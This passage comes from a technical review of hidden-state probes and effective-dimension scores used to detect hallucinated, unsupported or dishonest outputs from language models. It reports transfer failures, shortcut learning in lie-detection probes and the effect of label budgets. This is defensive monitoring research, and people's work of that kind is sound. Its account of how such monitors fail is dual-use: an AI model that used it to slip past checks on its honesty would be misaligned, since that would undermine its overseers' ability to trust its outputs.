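The AUROC on 2,700 held-out responses was 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer and 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Asking the same observers directly whether the answer contained unsupported claims gave an AUROC of only 0.418 to 0.728, though with a single untuned prompt. The smallest observer took about 60 milliseconds per answer.

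The average in step 2 was a better input than any single token. In a comparison on 5,000 training responses, it gave AUROCs of 0.733 to 0.803, while the second-last token, which earlier work had used, gave 0.632 to 0.703. Centring the hidden states of one answer subtracts this average, so a score based on the centred covariance of the answer's tokens would discard the information it contains.

These results also show that probes can work on RAGTruth, contrary to what *PARALLAX* had suggested. The difference is probably due in part to the amount of training data, because *PARALLAX* trained on only about 400 RAGTruth responses, and DRIFT had 49,164 inputs per response.

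Overfitting was a serious risk even with 15,090 responses. Without step 3's reduction to 512 components, the probe on the largest observer had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data and 0.801 on the test data. A stronger penalty on large weights fixed this about as well as the reduction did. Without either precaution, a comparison can make probes look much worse than they are.

The pooled AUROC of 0.894 somewhat overstates how well the probe detects unsupported content. The test set mixes responses from six models, whose rates of unsupported content range from 9% to 56%, so a probe can score higher by recognizing which kind of model wrote a response. When calculated separately for each model, the AUROC averaged 0.857. Length accounts for little of the result, since comparing only responses of similar length lowered the pooled AUROC to 0.881.

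Rathmayr and colleagues also left each of the six models out of the training data in turn. They estimate that the probe loses at most about 0.02 when judging a model it was not trained on. All six models date from 2023, so this doesn't show how well the probe would work on the more fluent errors of current models.

### What happens on new data

A probe that works on a new model can still fail on a new task. Rathmayr and colleagues applied probes trained on RAGTruth to HaluEval without retraining. The AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 for dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. The dialogue scores may be lower because RAGTruth contains no dialogue, but this doesn't explain the summary scores, since RAGTruth does contain summaries.

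Many other probes transfer worse. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on selected neurons in five models and tested them across six fields of knowledge. Their average AUROC was 0.783 in the field they were trained on and 0.563 in a different one. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained on two question sets and tested on a third, and found that neither its own method nor an ordinary linear probe transferred robustly. Probes can fail even when the task stays the same. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for medical answers largely kept working when the writing style changed but failed to transfer between two collections of exam questions.

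Probes may transfer poorly because the direction of the mean shift, δ, differs between data sets, so a direction learned on one is of little use on another. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, δ was nearly perpendicular from one data set to the next, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA that covered different categories of question. Even after adapting to a new data set using 500 labelled examples, probes on Mistral 7B averaged 0.703, far below the 0.931 they reached on their original data.

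Good performance on supplied answers may not carry over even to answers the model generates itself. In a small test on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5 7B, the shift direction from supplied answers had an AUROC of only 0.477 on the model's own answers, although a probe on the supplied answers had reached 0.943. High scores on paired answers are therefore weak evidence that a probe would work as a monitor.

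Probes can also do worse than chance on a new kind of data. In *PARALLAX*, a DRIFT probe trained on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.307 on HaluBench, so it ranked most pairs backwards. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found something similar in Llama 3.3 70B. Its probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but one trained on a special type of lying fell to about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. A probe trained on all the types together did well on each, so there are directions that work across several types, but training on one type may not find them.

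Some of these failures happen because a probe has learned something that only correlates with truth in its training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested whether lie-detection probes respond to how likely a reply is or to whether it follows instructions. Both factors partly explained why earlier probes failed when a model played a character with false beliefs. In one of the paper's test sets, every true reply followed the default system prompt and every false reply followed a prompt that assigned such a character, so a probe could score perfectly by recognizing the prompt.

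Dimension scores can't learn such shortcuts because they have no training data, but that doesn't make them accurate on new tasks. *HalluSAE* (2026) compared SAPLMA with EigenScore on HaluEval, which resembled the probe's training data, and on TriviaQA, which did not. On the paper's first measure, SAPLMA's score fell from 79 on HaluEval to 64 on TriviaQA, while EigenScore's stayed modest, at 61 and 62. EigenScore was ahead on the other two measures for TriviaQA.

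*From Signals to Transfer* (2026) is the broadest comparison of trained probes and training-free scores for an operator with no labels from the new task. It trained probes on existing benchmarks and applied them to open-ended questions in other fields. The best probes and the best training-free scores performed about equally well overall. Probes tended to do better on a Qwen model, while training-free scores often matched or beat them on Gemma and Llama. The probes needed one answer per question instead of five, but some combinations of method and field performed close to chance.

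### How many labels change the answer?

A modest number of labels from the right task can be enough to train a probe. In *PARALLAX*, SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best performance on TruthfulQA with 250 labelled examples. Setting a reliable threshold for a dimension score also takes several hundred labels, so an operator who has collected them could often train a probe instead. The probe would need more labelled examples to set its own threshold, because its scores on its training data overstate how well it performs.

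With few labels, a probe should have few adjustable weights. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* found that, with 200 labels or fewer, it was better to use the labels to choose three directions in the hidden states, then fit the probe on only those. With 500 or more labels, it was better to fit the probe on all the coordinates.

A large set of labels from another task is a poor substitute. Rathmayr and colleagues compared their 15,090 annotated responses with up to 428,619 question-answering examples that had no documents and were labeled automatically by word overlap. Probes trained on the smaller set had AUROCs 0.08 to 0.21 higher, even after the advantage of step 3 was removed. The two sets of probes also differed in layer and numerical precision, so not all of this gap comes from the labels. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that doubling or quadrupling a training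 set of 1,800 examples did not consistently improve results on new data. Using a middle layer instead of the last one helped more reliably.

Rare failures are harder to detect because an operator may have thousands of normal examples and only a handful of bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes under this imbalance on spam emails and on dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B. With one to ten bad examples, training on all the available normal examples instead of an equal number raised AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 bad examples, the difference almost disappeared.

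Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam examples. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but adding 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse, probably because they learned the style of the generated text. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge, so a handful of examples may not be enough for subtler failures.

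Sometimes there are no labels, for instance when nobody can check the answers or when the failure has never occurred. One option is to create false examples by corrupting ordinary responses. *PARALLAX* swapped names, changed numbers and reversed negations, then trained a probe to recognize the effect of these changes. The probe reached 0.68 on HaluBench and 0.57 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.50 for EigenScore on both. The other options are a probe trained on a related task and a label-free score, but an operator can't tell which of them works better without labels.

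## What does a high or low dimension say about the computation?

Effective dimension measures how many directions hidden states spread across, not what they represent, so a high or low value can have many causes. Researchers have linked high values to uncertainty, rich linguistic processing and varied text, and each explanation fits some of the evidence. Experiments that alter hidden states show that models depend on certain directions, but none appears to show that the number of directions itself affects behaviour.

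### Same dimension, different content

Suppose hidden states have three coordinates, for a text's subject, its tone and whether it contradicts something the model has learned. Four texts that differ in subject and tone lie at (3, 1, 0), (3, −1, 0), (−3, 1, 0) and (−3, −1, 0). Four others share a subject but differ in tone and in whether they contradict something the model has learned. They lie at (0, 1, 3), (0, −1, 3), (0, 1, −3) and (0, −1, −3).

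Both groups have variances of 9, 1 and 0, so both have a participation ratio of 1.22. A quarter turn moves one group exactly onto the other without changing any distance between points, so neighbour-based estimates of dimension are also equal. No measure of dimension can distinguish the two groups, even though only the second involves a conflict.

Similarly, *GRRR* (2026) finds that post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, almost exactly preserves the singular values of the weight matrices in real models, even when the resulting models behave differently. This result concerns weights rather than hidden states, but it shows that a spectrum can stay almost the same while a model's function changes.

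The same computation can also have two different dimensions. If we divide the first coordinate of the box with variances 8, 1 and 1 by 2.83, and multiply the next layer's weights for that coordinate by 2.83, the next layer computes the same result, but the participation ratio rises from 1.52 to 3. In a language model, the normalization steps between layers make the two changes cancel less exactly.

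*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented example to show that a model's confidence can change while the dimension of its hidden states stays the same. To predict the next token, a model compares its last hidden state with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. Suppose 999 tokens have similar vectors and one has a vector pointing the opposite way. Hidden states that point towards the 999 give them nearly equal probabilities, with an entropy of about 6.9. Reversing the sign of every hidden state doesn't change the shape of their distribution, so the dimension stays the same, but the single token now gets almost all the probability and the entropy falls to nearly zero. Pedashenko and colleagues acknowledge that training restricts real models, so dimension and confidence could still be related in practice.

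### What could produce a high or low value

| Value | Explanation | What would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| High | Doubt | The model spreads its probability over many next tokens |
| High | Live alternatives | The hidden states represent several specific answers or interpretations |
| High | Rich features | The model extracts many independent features from the text |
| High | Varied text | The text uses many different words and covers many topics |
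| High | Noise | Small random differences occur in many directions |
| Low | Confidence | The model's predictions or sampled answers agree |
| Low | Repetition | The same words or phrases recur |
| Low | Compression | The model keeps only the differences that matter for its task |
| Low | Collapse | One huge hidden state or coordinate dominates the spectrum |

Several of these explanations can apply at once, and an operator might want a warning about doubt but not about rich features or a varied vocabulary. The evidence that a high dimension reflects several answers remaining possible comes mainly from sampled answers. Effective rank rises when those answers differ, but differences in wording can raise it as well as differences in meaning.

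### Doubt or the kind of text?

Viswanathan and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect doubt to raise the dimension within a text. Suppose a model's predictions over the course of a text range evenly over every way of dividing probability among n tokens. These predictions fill n − 1 dimensions, and their average entropy is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

This is 1.93 for 10 tokens and 2.60 for 20, so in this toy case a higher dimension goes with more uncertainty. In Llama 3 8B, they found a correlation of 0.6 between the average entropy of a document's predictions and the logarithm of the dimension of its logits, the scores the model converts into probabilities.

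Pedashenko and colleagues found almost no correlation between dimension and prediction error once they controlled for text length. They calculated persistent homology dimension from the shortest network of links connecting all the points. In d dimensions, the length of this network grows in proportion to n^((d − 1)/d), where n is the number of points. Quadrupling the number of points therefore doubles the length on a plane and multiplies it by about 3.5 in ten dimensions.

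Differences in genre might explain the correlation that Viswanathan and colleagues found between dimension and uncertainty. They cut every document to 1,024 tokens, which rules out text length as an explanation, but the documents came from a collection with 22 sources. Pedashenko and colleagues found large differences between genres, with average dimensions of 7.5 to 8 for scientific and technical texts, 8 to 9 for news and encyclopedia articles, and 9 to 10.5 for opinion and fiction. If high-dimensional genres are also harder to predict, dimension and uncertainty would be correlated across a mixed collection even if they were unrelated within each genre. The two teams used different models and estimators, so their results don't establish whether genre explains the correlation.

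Vocabulary seems to explain part of the difference between genres. In Gemma-2 2B, dimension correlated at about 0.45 to 0.49 with several measures of varied wording, and at −0.40 with the overlap of content words between neighbouring sentences. Grammatical variety mattered little. Pedashenko and colleagues also tested 189 texts, each written at three levels of difficulty. Dimension averaged 9.5 for the elementary versions and 12.5 for the advanced ones. A monitor with one threshold for all texts would therefore tend to flag fiction and sophisticated writing more often than scientific abstracts.

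Genre may also have helped the classifier that Viswanathan and colleagues trained to detect malicious prompts from the dimension at each layer. It was right 90 to 94% of the time on three data sets of prompts with 500 to 1,000 tokens. But in one set, the harmless examples were ordinary documents from a general text collection, so the classifier could have learned to tell attacks from documents of any kind.

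The same experiment suggests that dimension and entropy carry different information. On one data set, a classifier using dimension was right 92% of the time, compared with 65% for one using the entropy of each layer's provisional predictions. On prompts of 100 to 200 tokens from that set, entropy was more accurate, at 94% compared with 60% for dimension.

Noise in the text doesn't have a consistent effect on dimension either. Pedashenko and colleagues replaced about a fifth of the letters in their texts with similar-looking characters. The median dimension rose from 8.7 to 9.5 in Gemma and from 8.1 to 9.8 in Qwen, but fell from 9.1 to 7.9 in RoBERTa, an older model that reads text in both directions.

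A low dimension can also be hard to interpret, because it may reflect repetition rather than confidence. At low sampling temperatures, text from the base version of Qwen3 8B had a low dimension, and the model was repeating itself. The instruction-tuned version repeated itself less, and its dimension rose more gradually with temperature, so repetition probably explains much of the drop in the base model.

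### The rise and fall across layers

In many models, dimension rises in the early layers and then falls. Cheng and colleagues, who kept one hidden state per passage, found that the rise usually begins around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and is mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the high-dimensional phase comes later, at about layers 17 to 23.

To find out what changes during this phase, they trained probes at every layer. As the dimension rose, the probes became worse at recovering a sentence's length and the words in it, but better at detecting swapped words, implausible orders of events and words that didn't fit. Accuracy on these detection tasks was at or near its maximum within the peak in dimension. Classifiers for sentiment and toxic language also performed best there.

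These results favour the explanation that a high dimension reflects rich features. Cheng and colleagues also found that models whose peak began earlier predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and surprisal across 15 combinations of model and text collection. Cheng and Antonello (2024) report in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* that layers with higher dimension tend to predict people's brain responses to language better. On initial evidence, they attribute this mainly to how models combine words into larger meanings, not to next-word prediction.

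But the probes remained accurate after the dimension had peaked and fallen. A high dimension may accompany the extraction of these features, though a model can evidently retain them when the dimension is lower.

Li and Subramani found a very different profile when they counted the principal components needed to explain a fixed share of the variance. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the count collapsed in the middle layers, then rose again just before the output. In Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2, it declined gradually. The collapse coincided with extremely large activations, up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B.

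Pythia 6.9B shows a high-dimensional phase in one study and a collapse in the other. The difference in measures can explain this. Huge activations lower the component count but can leave the distances among most points unchanged, and Cheng and colleagues' neighbour-based estimate depends on those distances. A low component count in Pythia's middle layers is therefore poor evidence that the model has discarded information.

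### Dimension during reasoning

Abstract processing can also coincide with a low neighbour-based dimension. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied models, mainly from the Qwen3 family, as they solved school mathematics problems step by step. They pooled the hidden states from successive generated tokens, applied a version of the Levina–Bickel estimate at each layer, and found that the dimension fell in the middle layers.

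They then tested whether these layers represent rules independently of particular words. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" follow the same pattern with different vocabularies. In the middle layers, sequences with the same pattern had more similar representations, and a probe trained on one vocabulary was better at recognizing the patterns in the other, while a probe for the words themselves did worse.

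Zhang et al. and Cheng et al. therefore agree that middle layers hold more abstract information and less about particular words, but they link this shift to opposite changes in dimension. The difference may come from the texts they used. Passages from books, websites and encyclopedias differ in many abstract ways, and a model has to process them before its hidden states can reflect those differences. Solutions to school mathematics problems vary in wording and numbers but follow similar steps, so a layer that discards the wording leaves fewer differences between them.

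A high dimension can also mean that a model has done very little processing. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) measured the correlation dimension of the hidden states of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as it wrote. In the first layer, the states looked much like a set of random vectors, because different tokens start out with nearly perpendicular vectors. By the last layer, the states formed a structure with far fewer dimensions.

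Sampling at a temperature of 0.6, instead of always choosing the most likely token, disrupted the structure in the last layer but hardly affected the first. A change in dimension can therefore come from the sampling method. Jaca and colleagues treat their estimate as an indicator of structure rather than a precise dimension, because it depends on how they measure distance.

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reports that dimension may not change at all from one reasoning step to the next. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) uses "intrinsic dimension" to mean how large a trainable addition to a model must be for the model to learn a task. This does not directly measure the spread of hidden states, so the paper's apparent link between low dimension and good reasoning may not apply to them.

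### When better models have a higher dimension

Yin and colleagues found that, among answers from one version of a model, true answers had a lower local dimension than false ones. During instruction tuning, however, average dimension and accuracy rose together. These findings can both hold because the first compares answers within a single version of the model, while the second compares averages across versions.

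Suppose that before training, half the answers are true, and the average dimension is 10 for true answers and 14 for false ones, so the overall average is 12. After training, 60% of the answers are true, and the averages have risen to 12 for true answers and 16 for false ones. True answers still have the lower dimension, but the overall average has risen to 13.6.

If the averages had stayed at 10 for true answers and 14 for false ones, the improvement in accuracy would have lowered the overall average to 11.6, so something else about the training must have raised the dimension. Yin and colleagues suggest that training on 756 different tasks made the model's representations richer. That would fit the contrasting result from *Less is More*, where further training on one kind of dialogue lowered the local dimension for that kind.

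The effect also depends on the training method. Li and colleagues found that effective rank rises when developers train a model on example answers or on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This training improves performance on data similar to the training data but makes the model less robust on other data. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers lowers effective rank and improves the rewarded behaviour, but makes outputs less varied. A change in dimension between two versions of a model therefore doesn't show which version is better.

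### Does changing the dimension change the behaviour?

In the most direct intervention, Li and colleagues either removed the 10 or 50 directions with the most variance from models' hidden states or kept only those directions. They tested the models on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the accuracy for three of the six models.

| Model | Unaltered | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
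|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 97.0% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

Removing the strongest directions made almost no difference, while keeping only those directions reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. The models therefore rely on information in many weaker directions. This is a problem for the participation ratio, which depends mainly on the strongest ones. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and a hundred others have a variance of 1 each. Removing the strong direction raises the participation ratio from about 4 to 100, but might barely affect the model's answers.

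The experiment shows that the weaker directions matter for this task, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. Keeping only ten directions limits the dimension to ten and also deletes whatever the other directions represented, and that loss of information is enough to explain the errors.

Zhang and colleagues also removed attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell most when they removed the heads they had identified as combining information. These heads are concentrated in the middle layers. The drop shows that they matter for reasoning, but the experiment didn't directly set the dimension of the hidden states.

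Pedashenko and colleagues come closest to explaining dimension through interpretable features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into thousands of features, to find features that correlated with dimension. Features of formal, academic prose tended to accompany lower dimension (correlations as strong as −0.43), while a feature of personal, conversational writing tended to accompany higher dimension (0.40). Strengthening individual features during generation changed the style in the expected way. For example, a plain text about a faulty Ford Falcon became either a research report or a story about a mechanic named John.

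They say these features causally affect dimension, but the steering results in the main text show changes in style and don't include measurements of dimension before and after steering. Even if the dimension did change, the result would show that style affects dimension, not that dimension affects what a model does.

Cheng and colleagues leave the question of cause to future work, and suggest testing it by removing layers or restricting their dimension during processing. No published study appears to have changed the dimension of a language model's hidden states while keeping the information in them the same.

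The direction a probe learns is easier to test because it has a named target. Li and Subramani computed the average difference between the hidden states of two grammatical forms, such as "-ed" and "-ing" verbs, and added it to the hidden state of a word like "jumped". In most models, this often made a classifier assign the word to the other form. But they tested the effect on the classifier, not on the model's text, so the model itself may not use the direction the same way. A probe can also learn something that merely accompanies its target, such as the style of false answers.

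Researchers can move hidden states along a direction and observe how the model's output changes, as in the experiments that shifted models between relying on stored knowledge and relying on a contradictory passage. A dimension score has no single corresponding intervention. Adding noise, introducing a second topic and removing a dominant direction can all raise the participation ratio, but they would probably affect the output differently.
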